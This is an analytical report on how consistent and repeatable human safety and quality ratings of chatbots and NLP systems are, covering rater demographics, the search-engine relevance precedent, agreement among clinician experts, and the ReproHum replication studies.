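People in the same demographic group may also have little in common as raters. *GRASP* (2023), a method for finding groups that share a perspective, divides the agreement inside a group by the group's cross-replication reliability with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders. In a large international set of ratings of offensive text, the ratio was 1.07 for raters aged 18 to 30 and 1.02 for women. For raters aged 30 to 50 it was 0.85, so they agreed slightly less with each other than with other people. A laboratory that replaced some of these raters with people of another age would see little change in agreement.

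### How a small difference moves a whole score

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) supply the missing analysis of country in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. They searched 1,062 candidate records for sets of safety ratings that recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from, and found only eight. They then grouped countries into cultural zones using answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. A rater's zone helped to predict ratings in six of the eight sets, including the 990 conversations, where the zones only separate India from the United States.

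Across the eight sets, cultural zone reduced the unexplained variance between raters by about 5% on average, and age, gender and ethnicity together reduced it by a similar amount. These groupings therefore left most of the differences between raters unexplained. Homan and colleagues also found that demographics explained little. In their data, a rater one standard deviation stricter than average had about 2.3 times the average rater's odds of giving a more severe rating, and adding demographics to the model barely changed that figure.

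Where a laboratory's raters come from can affect a chatbot's score even when group membership explains little of the variation between raters. Suppose that raters mark an average of 10% of answers "unsafe", with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between raters, and that belonging to one of two equally sized groups explains 5% of the variance. The total variance is 10² = 100, of which the groups account for 5. Each group's average then lies √5, or about 2.2 points, from the overall average. One group would mark about 8% of the chatbot's answers unsafe and the other about 12%.

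Differences between individuals have 19 times the variance of differences between groups, but they largely cancel out when ratings are averaged. In a panel of 100 raters from one group, they add an error of √(95/100), or about one point, to the average. Recruiting 1,000 raters from that group would cut the error to 0.3 points but would not change the 4.5-point gap between the groups. So the choice of group can still determine whether a chatbot passes a safety limit, even though knowing a rater's group hardly helps to predict that person's rating.

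The gap also probably varies from answer to answer. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that roughly 10% of the items in their data are culturally sensitive, meaning that raters with a particular set of cultural values find them unsafe but an evaluator who ignored culture would probably label them safe. The estimate excludes items that one group finds safe and everyone else finds unsafe.

Some evaluators have responded by asking raters to judge safety for a specific country. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety test, gives each answer to three bilingual raters who have lived in the country concerned. They decide whether the answer encourages or enables harm, crime or danger within that country's legal and social context. A panel in another country would be answering a different question, so a fair replication would need new raters from the original country.

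### The precedent from search engines

Disagreement between judges was a problem for search engine designers decades before modern chatbots existed. To test a search engine, an evaluator asks an assessor to mark the documents relevant to a topic, then scores the engine on how well it finds them. Another assessor may mark different documents. Voorhees (1998), a researcher at NIST, studied whether this affects which engine scores best. For each of 48 search topics, three people judged the documents independently. According to slides from NIST, there were 14 assessors.

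The assessors disagreed a great deal. A common measure of agreement, *overlap*, divides the number of documents that both people marked relevant by the number that at least one of them did. If two people each mark 100 documents and have 60 in common, their overlap is 60 / 140, or 0.43. Overlap between pairs of assessors ranged from 0.42 to 0.49. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012) reports a similar overlap in a later search evaluation. It also notes Voorhees's conclusion that a search engine can hardly be expected to exceed 65% precision at 65% recall, because one person's choices match another's only that well.

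The ranking of the engines barely changed. Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two rankings agree, is 1 if every pair of systems is in the same order and −1 if every pair is reversed. It averaged 0.938 between rankings based on different assessors, according to slides from NIST, so only about 3% of pairs swapped places. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) lists a lower but still high value of 0.89 for Voorhees's work, which means that between 5% and 6% of pairs swapped. Her research covered two collections of topics, which may account for the difference.

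The engines' scores depended on the assessor. Their ranking probably stayed stable because a strict assessor lowers every engine's score on a topic, and because averaging over 48 topics reduces the effect of each person's preferences. A safety evaluation has the same protection only if the same raters judge all the chatbots. If one pool rates chatbot A and a stricter pool rates chatbot B, the difference in strictness will look like a difference between the chatbots.

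Newer repeats are somewhat less reassuring. Parry and colleagues had eight academics rejudge documents from a 2019 search test. The academics often agreed poorly with the original assessors, yet their judgments ranked the systems similarly (tau was 0.88 to 0.90). Systems built on large language models, or trained to imitate them, moved most in the ranking, and several of them dropped. Developers had used this test for years, and Parry and colleagues suspect that some systems had adapted to the original assessors' tastes. When the researchers scored the human judges as if they were search engines, the best systems did nearly as well, which leaves the test little room to distinguish between those systems.

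*Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023), on search across languages, also compares system rankings under two sets of assessors. On the main measure of search quality, the rank correlation (tau) between the two rankings was 0.83 for Chinese but 0.65 for another language, where about one in six pairs of systems changed order. Only 28 combinations of topic and language had second judgments, so chance may explain part of the drop.

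Voorhees's result therefore makes it plausible that different rater pools would agree on which of two chatbots is safer when the difference is large. It gives less reason to expect agreement on how to rank chatbots that are about equally safe, and none to expect agreement on safety scores. Chatbots could also have the same problem as the newer search systems, because developers train them on human ratings, and a chatbot trained on one pool's preferences may look safer to that pool than to any other.

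### Error, or a real difference of view?

Researchers used to treat disagreement between raters mainly as error. On this view, every answer has a correct label, and each rater judges it with some random error. If two pools gave a chatbot different scores, at least one run must have had too few ratings, careless raters or unclear instructions. The laboratories would need to collect more ratings and clarify their instructions, and the average of both runs would be a better estimate than either one.

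Many researchers now think that some disagreement reflects real differences in what people consider harmful. In that case, two groups of raters can disagree and each be right about the population they come from. If raters in one country find 4% of a chatbot's answers unsafe and raters in another find 12%, the average of 8% is wrong for both countries. The laboratories should publish both scores and treat the difference as a finding. A regulator should use the score from the people it is supposed to protect.

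A laboratory can test whether a gap between two countries' results comes from a difference between their rater pools or from noise by repeating the evaluation within each pool. Suppose the first country's raters give 4% and then 5%, and the second country's give 12% and then 11%. Both results replicate within their own pool, so the gap comes from a difference between the pools. If the first country's raters instead give 4% and then 11%, the evaluation is too noisy to compare the countries. A normalised cross-replication value well below 1 also points to a difference between pools, provided that each pool's reliability is high enough for the value to be trustworthy.

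However, a stable difference between groups may come from what raters know rather than what they value. Assessors from outside the United States told Parry and colleagues that topics centred on American life were hard to judge. One query asked for the meaning of "dog day afternoon", which is both a phrase and the title of a film. Similarly, a rater who abhors racial violence but has never heard of lynching might call the chatbot's cheerful reply safe. The laboratory could check by explaining the reference and asking again, since the verdict should change only if it came from ignorance.

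Ratings of chatbots and offensive text provide evidence of both sincere disagreement and rater error. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes models trained to imitate the majority labels of each demographic group in DICES. The groups appeared to follow different rules about misinformation, such as whether a chatbot should gently redirect the user, refuse outright or give practical advice. Random error would not produce coherent rules, but the comparison does not show that belonging to a group causes a person to hold them. Individual raters were inconsistent in the retest by Abercrombie and colleagues, which supports the error explanation. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues concede that they cannot yet separate sincere disagreement in DICES from mistakes and poor task design.

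Real differences of view also do not follow demographic lines closely. Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier research in which raters' moral values and individual habits predicted their safety labels better than demographics did. A laboratory could therefore match another's mix of ages, sexes and ethnicities exactly and still recruit people with different views. It could check for this by asking its raters about their values, but Saakyan and colleagues warn that this is expensive and hard on a large scale.

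## Do experts agree better than the public?

Laboratories that doubt ordinary raters' knowledge can hire experts instead, but experts do not always agree well. In two 2026 studies, mental health clinicians rated how safely chatbots had responded to people in distress. Three psychiatrists in one study agreed poorly on every question, while six clinicians in the other agreed closely. The six clinicians answered specific questions about what the chatbot had done, which probably explains an important part of the difference, but the studies differed in too many other ways to tell how much.

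### Experts and crowdworkers on the same conversations

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) asked experts and crowdworkers to rate empathy, not safety, in the same 200 conversations, where one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Across 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between two experts and 0.33 between the crowdworkers and the experts' median rating. The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts did on 18 of the questions.

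The experts' agreement depended heavily on what they were judging. Their median kappa was 0.76 for whether a reply explored the other person's experiences and feelings, but 0.29 for whether the same reply communicated an understanding of those feelings. Raters have to infer understanding, whereas they can point to a question in the text as evidence of exploration.

The experts were not necessarily more correct than the crowdworkers. In one set of conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies, and the crowdworkers' ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were on six of nine questions. Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowdworkers and the people who had asked for support may simply have both rated generously.

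### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to psychosis. They collected 360 replies, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three psychiatrists practised with the rubric for 90 minutes, then scored every reply independently, without knowing which model wrote it. They gave each reply 1 to 5 points on eight factors: severity of potential harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical usefulness and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the chatbot explained its limits and recommended professional help.

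The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. By the rule of thumb Jafari and colleagues use, anything below 0.40 is poor. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, worse than chance, which they interpret to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low.

That interpretation is probably wrong, because the ICC for boundaries was slightly above zero. Alpha can be negative even when two raters put replies in the same order, if one is much stricter than the other. Suppose one psychiatrist scores four replies 4, 4, 4 and 5, and another scores them 2, 2, 2 and 3. Alpha, which is calculated from squared differences, is −0.47, because the gap in strictness is larger than the differences between replies. The ICC for agreement is 0.11, and the ICC for consistency, which ignores strictness,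 is 1.

The psychiatrists also seem to have applied different standards when scoring boundaries. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2, while psychiatrist A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. In an interview afterwards, C reported giving a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not claim to offer therapy.

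Jafari and colleagues trace the disagreement to three clinical approaches. A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, B asked whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and C paid most attention to the user's culture and circumstances. All three are reasonable, but the rubric may also have contributed. It required a "clear role statement" for a 4, which supports C's reading. It described a 2 as both lacking a disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, so a reply that lacked a disclaimer but did not overstep fitted neither score. A and C would probably have given the same answer to a yes-or-no question about whether the chatbot called itself an AI, even if they disagreed about how much it mattered.

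The interviews do not show how much of the disagreement came from clinical approach. The psychiatrists explained their scores after giving them, and people can offer coherent reasons for inconsistent judgments. Nobody scored the same reply twice, so lasting differences in approach are hard to distinguish from ordinary inconsistency.

Jafari and colleagues also appear to misread their own harm scales. In their rubric, a 5 for severity means "no foreseeable harm", but they treat rater C's high average scores for severity (4.73) and likelihood of harm (4.78) as a sign that C saw the most danger. If C followed the rubric, C found the replies nearly harmless but poor on boundaries and empathy.

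Raters disagreed most on some of the most dangerous subjects. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement by the *mean absolute deviation*, the average distance of the scores from their centre. It was 0.598 points for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for those about self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. They say in their abstract that disagreement was higher for suicide and self-harm than for every other category, but the figure for hallucinations was slightly higher than both, at 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022), but it is only about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

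### Six clinicians with a checklist

VERA-MH, developed by the US mental health company Spring Health, is an automated test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. One language model plays the user, the chatbot under test replies, and another model, the judge, grades the conversation. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked the judge by asking six clinicians to grade 90 of these conversations. Each conversation received independent grades from three of them. The clinicians and researchers all worked for Spring Health.

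The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had given a 24-hour crisis contact. Their answers produced a rating on each of five dimensions: detecting risk, confirming it, guiding the user to human care, holding a supportive conversation and respecting the limits of AI. The possible ratings were "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant". The most serious fault on a dimension determined its rating.

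The clinicians' alpha was 0.77, with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.82. All three gave the same rating in 75% of cases, and pairs of clinicians agreed 83% of the time. But when two clinicians disagreed, the most common combination was "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two extremes. Under the scoring rule, this can easily happen if one clinician notices a missing crisis number and another overlooks it.

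With GPT-4o as the judge, alpha between the judge and the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. A majority verdict is steadier than one person's rating, so this does not make the judge more reliable than a clinician. When Bentley and colleagues counted the judge as one more rater beside the clinicians, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as without it. The four models they tried as judges matched between 77% and 85% of the consensus ratings of "high potential for harm", so each missed at least one in seven of the worst failures.

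### Why the two results differ

| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters** | 3 psychiatrists, chosen for their different backgrounds | 6 clinicians from one company |
| **Material** | 360 single replies | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns |
| **Questions** | 8 general scales from 1 to 5 | 30 specific items, combined into 5 ratings |
| **Preparation** | 90 minutes of calibration | Training, calibration and feedback between batches |
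| **Scores** | Mostly high: each rater averaged 3.6 to 4.2 | 31% best practice, 34% suboptimal, 24% high potential for harm, 12% not relevant |
| **Alpha, all ratings together** | 0.15 | 0.77 |

The choice of coefficient does not explain the gap, since it remains when both studies use alpha. But combining all the ratings flatters both results. Suppose raters answer two questions about every conversation, and the usual answer is "harmful" to the first question 90% of the time and to the second 10% of the time. Raters who answer at random in these proportions, without reading anything, will agree 82% of the time. Half of all the answers are "harmful", so the formula expects only 50% agreement by chance:

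kappa = (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64

Combining ratings across dimensions can make raters look better at telling conversations apart than they are. In the psychiatrist study, the eight separate alphas average 0.03, compared with 0.15 when combined. The Spring Health clinicians chose "high potential for harm" in 54% of their ratings on confirming risk but 1.5% of those on detecting it, so their reliability of 0.77 probably overstates how well they distinguished conversations on any one dimension.

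The spread of scores could explain much of the difference. Suppose real differences between replies have a variance of 0.2 and the raters contribute 0.6. The ICC is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. If the same raters judge more varied replies, with a variance of 1.8, the ICC rises to 1.8 / 2.4, or 0.75, even though the raters are no better at judging. The psychiatrists saw mostly good replies, at least by their own harm scores, while the Spring Health clinicians saw both good and bad conversations. But a narrow spread cannot explain the result for boundaries, where the average scores of A and C were 1.7 points apart.

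Studies in which the same experts judged the same material in more than one way, as in the research on empathy, give better evidence of how the question affects agreement. In *SciHazard* (2026), a test of dangerous scientific requests, three experts with doctorates assessed 173 cases. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.57 for overall harmfulness, 0.81 for "executability" and 0.77 for "net-new risk". The experts and cases were the same for all three, so neither can explain the difference. However, each case took about an hour and a half to assess and then went through further review, so few safety teams would have the resources to copy the procedure.

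Spring Health's earlier results also suggest that the form and the training helped. In a pilot described in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), 15 clinicians used an earlier rubric after limited training. Any two of them gave different ratings 57% of the time, compared with 17% in the later study. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) credits the item-by-item format with making ratings more consistent. That is plausible, but the company also changed the training, the clinicians and the conversations between the two studies. In the later study, alpha was already 0.81 on the first 30 conversations, before the clinicians had received any feedback, so feedback between batches was not necessary for high agreement.

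Even specific questions do not guarantee agreement. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, doctors judge whether an answer meets a given criterion, yes or no. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 doctors. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases, which corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.4 because 77% of their answers were "yes". The doctor's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in the answers, so differences in general strictness mattered little. Most of the variation was specific to the case. It could reflect either lasting differences of view or inconsistency, because no doctor judged the same case twice.

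These doctors disagreed more often when information was missing. They split on 28% of cases in which the user's message was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, but on only 13% when the medicine itself was uncertain, the same rate as when nothing was uncertain. This could help explain the psychiatrists' results, because they saw only one message and one reply and had to guess the rest. Psychiatrist B said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." The Spring Health clinicians, by contrast, could read a whole conversation. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement in the HealthBench data, so it is unlikely to be the main cause.

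The choice of raters may have affected agreement in opposite ways in the two studies. Jafari and colleagues deliberately recruited psychiatrists with different outlooks, which would tend to increase disagreement. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians from one employer may share habits and rules about risk, which would tend to reduce it. Comparing the two studies can't separate the effect of the raters from that of the checklist. A laboratory would need to have both kinds of clinician answer both sets of questions, about both single replies and whole conversations.

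A checklist can also produce agreement by settling a dispute before the rating starts. Under the VERA-MH rubric, it is "suboptimal" for a chatbot not to remind the user that it is an AI. Psychiatrists A and C disagreed on a similar question, but the VERA-MH developers answered it in advance, so their clinicians only had to report whether the reminder was there. An alpha of 0.77 therefore shows that colleagues can apply this standard consistently, not that clinicians in general would choose it. Another laboratory could write a rubric closer to A's view, achieve the same reliability and give the same chatbot a different score.

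### Would more experts help?

Jafari told Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) that averaging the scores of disagreeing experts does not reach the truth, whether there are 3, 10 or 1,000 of them. This is right about which clinical approach is best, but wrong if it means that a larger panel would be no more reliable. If r is the ICC of one rater, the ICC for the average of K raters from the same pool is:

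K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

For boundaries, the least reliable factor in the study, r is 0.087. The formula gives 0.22 for three psychiatrists, 0.49 for ten and 0.74 for thirty. The figure for three matches the published one. For severity of harm, the formula gives 0.41, 0.70 and 0.87. These projections assume that the three psychiatrists are typical of the pool, which is doubtful because the researchers chose them to be different. But if raters tend to agree even slightly about which replies are better, averaging the scores of more raters will produce a steadier result.

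A stable average may still be a score that no rater would give. If half of a large panel gives a reply 4 for boundaries because it recommends a doctor, and the other half gives it 2 because it has no disclaimer, the average will be close to 3 every time. A developer could still use that average to compare chatbots, since adding disclaimers would raise a chatbot's scores from half the panel and probably not lower the rest. But the average does not show whether disclaimers should be compulsory, and relying on it leaves that decision to whoever chose the panel.

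Surveying more experts would also show how the profession divides. One of three psychiatrists insisted on an explicit disclaimer. Even if the three had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all psychiatrists who agree would be about 1% to 91%. If 33 of 100 randomly chosen psychiatrists insisted on a disclaimer, the interval would narrow to 24% to 43%.

Jafari and colleagues polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, and Stanford HAI reports that the psychiatrists split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. This makes it less likely that the original three were unusual in disagreeing. But the published account includes neither exact figures nor an explanation of how the researchers chose the replies. An even split could come from rival schools of thought or from many individuals who were each unsure.

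Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their clinical approach before rating. With several experts for each approach, a laboratory could test whether approach causes the disagreement. If it does, experts who share an approach should agree much better with one another than with the rest. The original study could not test this because it had only one psychiatrist for each approach.

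## What happens when another laboratory repeats a human evaluation?

There seems to be no published study in which a second laboratory re-rated the same chatbot conversations for safety. The best indirect evidence comes from natural language processing, the field that covers translators, summarisers and chatbots. Between 2023 and 2025, laboratories in the ReproHum project repeated 26 human evaluations of language systems. Evaluations with many raters usually produced scores fairly close to the originals, and those with only a few raters usually did not. Sometimes the systems ranked in the same order even though their scores had changed.

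### Most evaluations cannot be repeated

ReproHum's organisers first had to find evaluations that other laboratories could repeat. Belz, Thomson and colleagues searched two leading NLP venues and found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned human evaluation and participants (*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, 2023). They dropped unsuitable studies, including any that needed highly specialised raters, such as doctors, or would have cost more than about $2,000 in rater payments. Of the 116 papers left, 59 did not make clear how many people had taken part.

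The team could have repeated fewer than 5% of these studies from published information alone, so it emailed all 116 sets of authors. Only 39% replied. Many who replied could not help, most often because they had been graduate students who had since moved on without keeping the files. The team obtained full details for 15 papers, or 13%. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, estimate a higher figure, about 20% with the authors' help. Either way, most human evaluations in the field cannot be repeated. The studies in which clinicians rated mental health chatbots would have failed at the first stage, because they needed specialists.

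The organisers chose six experiments and soon found faults in five while preparing them. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) reports that they eventually found faults in every experiment they had selected. Some researchers had given raters the wrong system's texts. Others had made a programming mistake when trying to randomise the order of items, or had excluded people who failed an attention check but kept their completed work. In one case, the researchers had combined ratings by choosing a preferred rater instead of taking an average.

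Any of these faults could change a system's score even if the raters' judgements stayed the same. The organisers chose to standardise and correct each experiment rather than repeat its mistakes, although this meant it was no longer the same experiment. They then had two laboratories repeat the corrected version from the same instructions. The laboratories could not contact the original researchers or each other. Where the original method was unclear, the organisers agreed on a solution for both laboratories to use, so some differences from the original results may come from those choices.

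Human evaluations are still poorly reported. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long texts written by AI. Only about half included the guidelines raters followed, even though the team gave credit for any information at all. Finding such details also takes judgment. In a trial on five papers, the assistants' answers to yes-or-no questions matched the lead researchers' consensus 81% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.51.

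### How far a score has moved

To compare repeats of very different experiments, ReproHum uses a corrected form of the coefficient of variation, written CV\*. Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, defines it as follows, where n is the number of runs, including the original:

CV\* = (1 + 1/(4n)) × corrected standard deviation / mean

One repeated experiment evaluated software that writes questions and answers about children's stories. Five raters in each run scored the readability of each question and answer from 1 to 5. The main system averaged 4.71 in the original and 3.85 in the repeat.

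The calculation first shifts the scale to start at 0, which turns the scores into 3.71 and 2.85, with a mean of 3.28. Without this shift, a scale from 1 to 5 would give a smaller CV\* than a scale from 0 to 4 for the same change in opinion, because its mean is higher.

The ordinary standard deviation of two numbers is their difference divided by √2, here 0.86 / 1.414 = 0.608. Standard deviations calculated from very few numbers tend to be too small, so the formula divides by a correction factor, which is 0.798 for two runs. The corrected standard deviation is therefore 0.762. With two runs, 1 + 1/(4n) is 1.125, so:

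CV\* = 1.125 × 0.762 / 3.28 = 0.261, or 26.1%

For two runs, the constants in the formula almost cancel out, so CV\* is very nearly the difference between the scores divided by their average. Here that is 0.86 / 3.28 = 26.2%. A reader can check most two-run results this way without the correction factors.

Belz and her colleagues call a CV\* of up to about 10% good, 10% to 30% medium, and anything higher poor. These bands reflect what past repeats have achieved, not how much error a user can accept, so a regulator might find even a "good" result too imprecise if a chatbot's score is close to a legal limit.

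CV\* also depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. Suppose one laboratory finds 2% of a chatbot's answers unsafe and another finds 4%. The CV\* is about 66% for the unsafe share, which is poor, but about 2% for the safe share (98% and 96%), which is excellent. Safety teams usually count rare failures, so their evaluations could look much less repeatable than a quality evaluation with the same absolute error.

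### Scores and rankings in the latest repeats

All three sources of questions in the readability experiment scored between 0.57 and 0.94 points lower in the repeat, but they stayed in the same order, with the human-written questions first. The new raters were apparently stricter about everything. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for this experiment and five others. ReproNLP is a series of annual events at which laboratories report their repeats.

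| What the raters judged | Raters in each run | Average CV\* | Pairs of systems in the same order as in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 7 | 1.1% | 6 of 6 |
| Whether a paraphrase kept the meaning | 120 in each repeat | 4.1% | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Readability of questions and answers | 5 | 25.9% | 3 of 3 |
| Whether a restyled sentence kept the meaning | 6 | 29.9% | 6 of 15 |
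| Overall quality of summaries | 4 | 33.9% | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
| Factual errors in definitions | 2 | 58.7% | 1 of 3 |

The fourth experiment in the table, where 6 of 15 pairs held, compared ways of rewriting a sentence in a different style. Raters used a slider from 0 to 100. One system, a paraphraser, came first in the original with about 90 points and last in the repeat with 46, and this alone accounts for five of the nine pairs that failed. The other four failures involve systems that the original raters had placed within 1.5 points of each other, so their order had meant little in the first place. (The original paper gave the scores only as a bar chart, and the second laboratory had to estimate them by counting pixels.)

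Apart from the paraphraser, the repeat did not reverse any clear difference. But a fall of 44 points is too large to ignore, and Belz and colleagues do not explain it. The two panels may have had different ideas about what counts as keeping the meaning, or one laboratory may have prepared the texts incorrectly.

The experiment on factual errors is more troubling because its subject is closer to safety. Two raters, who could use the internet, marked whether each definition of a scientific term contained an error. In the original, both raters found an error in 16% of one system's definitions, 33% of another's and 67% of a third's. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the large differences between the systems almost disappeared.

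Agreement between its own raters would not have warned either laboratory that the other pair would reach very different conclusions about the systems. The researchers also published the share of definitions in which at least one rater found an error, which makes it possible to calculate Krippendorff's alpha for each system. It was 0.44 to 0.61 in the original and 0.41 to 0.52 in the repeat, which indicates moderate agreement within each pair. Similarly, raters in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur agreed with others in their own city about which faces looked contented, but not with raters in the other city.

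The disagreement over summary quality is less serious. Raters ranked summaries from two systems, and a lower average rank was better. One system averaged 1.38 against the other's 1.57 in the original study and 1.27 against 1.33 in the first repeat, but did slightly worse in the second, with 1.49 against 1.46. The two systems may be about equally good.

Belz and colleagues have several times seen repeat evaluations reproduce the ranking of systems well but their scores only moderately well. They have never seen the reverse. A change in how strictly evaluators score would explain the first pattern, while the reverse should occur only when several systems have nearly equal scores.

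### What the more repeatable experiments had in common

Across all 26 experiments, the average CV\* ranged from 1.08% to 149.72%. It was below 20% in half of them and above 30% in five. Two laboratories repeated 18 of the experiments, and one repeated the other eight. Values based on three runs are not strictly comparable with values based on two, so these counts are only a rough guide.

The number of raters has the clearest association with repeatability. In 14 experiments, every run whose size is known had at least seven raters, and 13 of these had a CV\* below 23%. In 11 experiments, every run had between two and six raters. Three of these had a CV\* below 10%, but all three came from the same original paper, and the other eight had values between 26% and 150%. (The remaining experiment had four raters in the original and many more in a repeat.)

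Differences in strictness between raters are a good reason to expect this pattern. If raters' personal averages on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average scores from two panels of five will typically differ by about 0.5 points for that reason alone, while those from two panels of 100 will differ by about 0.1. The drop in all the readability scores is larger than this but has the same form.

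The evidence that fewer response options help is weaker than it first appears. Belz and colleagues note that nearly all the experiments with a CV\* below 11% offered raters no more than three options. Their table shows that seven of those nine experiments did, but so did 10 of the other 17, so offering few options hardly separates the good results from the rest. The experiment on factual errors, which had one of the worst results, offered only "yes" and "no".

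Relative rating, in which raters compare systems' outputs with one another, had an average CV\* of 16.4%, compared with 23.1% for absolute rating, in which they score each output separately. Without two absolute-rating experiments that repeated very poorly, the absolute average falls to 14.5%. Even with those experiments included, the median is higher for relative rating (20.5%) than for absolute rating (18.2%). The comparison therefore does not establish that either method gives more repeatable scores.

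Relative rating has an advantage that these averages don't reflect. In the two best experiments of 2025, a system's score was essentially how often raters preferred it minus how often they rejected it. Every preference for one system counts against another, so the scores always add up to about zero and a strict panel cannot lower them all, whereas the readability raters could. But these scores don't measure whether any of the systems is good enough.

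The two experiments with the highest CV\*, 85% and 150%, both asked raters to count things. In one, raters counted how many facts in a text contradicted the underlying data. When raters in the same original study counted supported facts, the CV\* was only 12%. Errors were probably much rarer than correct facts, and a small absolute difference between two small counts produces a large CV\*, as it does with unsafe answers.

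These patterns are correlations in a small sample. The 26 experiments come from only about 18 papers, so several share the same raters, texts and design choices. The features also occur together. For example, two relative experiments on whether a text kept its meaning had a CV\* of 4% and 6%, and the absolute one had 30%, but the relative ones also had at least 120 raters in each repeat, while the absolute one had six. A laboratory would need to vary one feature at a time to find out which matters.

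### Can a language model settle the dispute?

When two laboratories disagree, a third panel of people could show which result is more typical, but it would be expensive. Huidrom and Belz (2025) explored language models as a cheaper check in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*. For the 2025 repeats, ReproNLP's organisers gave several models nearly the same instructions as the human raters. They used as many models for each item as there had been people, and combined the models' answers in the same way.

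They tried this on the three disputed experiments. The models found a factual error in 25%, 35% and 85% of the three systems' definitions, which put the systems in the same order as the original experiment. For restyled sentences, the models' judgements matched the original on 10 of 15 pairs and the repeat on 9, so they did not settle the disagreement between the two. For summaries, the models' judgements favoured the same system as the original and the first repeat.

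Belz and colleagues count the summaries as a success for the method, but the models ranked the two systems almost equally, with average ranks of 1.33 and 1.35. That gap is even smaller than the one in the second repeat, which had reversed the order. The result on factual errors is more convincing, because the models reproduced a large difference that the repeat had missed.

Even there, the models are not fully independent, because they learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes. Agreement among three models may therefore be worth less than agreement among three people. Belz and colleagues also point out that a panel that disagrees with the models has not necessarily done poor work, since it may contain unusual people. In a safety evaluation, those people might belong to a group that the chatbot harms, and a laboratory that relied on the models to settle the disagreement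 would discard their view.

### How close these repeats come to safety

Few of the 26 experiments concern safety. Most test whether a text is fluent, informative or faithful to its source. In the one closest to safety, which Belz uses as an example, language models wrote inferences about news headlines, such as how readers might react, and raters judged whether these inferences were socially and politically acceptable. The average CV\* was 10.5%, and two of the three pairs of systems kept their order. The published rank correlations imply that the third pair was tied in one of the runs, so the repeat did not reverse any pair.

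The same researchers also had people rate the overall quality of the inferences on a five-point scale. For quality, the average CV\* was 44.8%, and the repeat ranked the three systems in the opposite order. Acceptability judgments were therefore much more repeatable than quality ratings, which is mildly encouraging for safety work. But raters had two options for acceptability and five for quality, and one experiment with three systems cannot show whether the difference came from what they were judging or the scale they used.

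Safety evaluations may be harder to repeat than most of these experiments because they often concern whole conversations rather than sentences or short texts, and because unsafe answers can be rare. However, the best safety guidelines are far more detailed than an instruction to judge whether a text is "readable", which could make safety evaluations easier to repeat. The ReproHum results are good evidence that a competent second laboratory using a small panel can get a different score, but they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens with safety ratings.

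### Two companies test each other's models

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for safety and published the results in August. Anthropic describes the two sets of tests as simultaneous. Each company used its own tests, so this was not a replication between laboratories. OpenAI (2025) ran its internal evaluations on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and compared these models with four of its own. Anthropic ran different evaluations on OpenAI's models.

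The exchange could still show whether two laboratories with different methods reach similar conclusions. OpenAI reports that its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did well in Anthropic's tests, as they had in OpenAI's own. This gives some support to the broad claim that these models perform well, but it does not show that either company would have obtained the other's scores.

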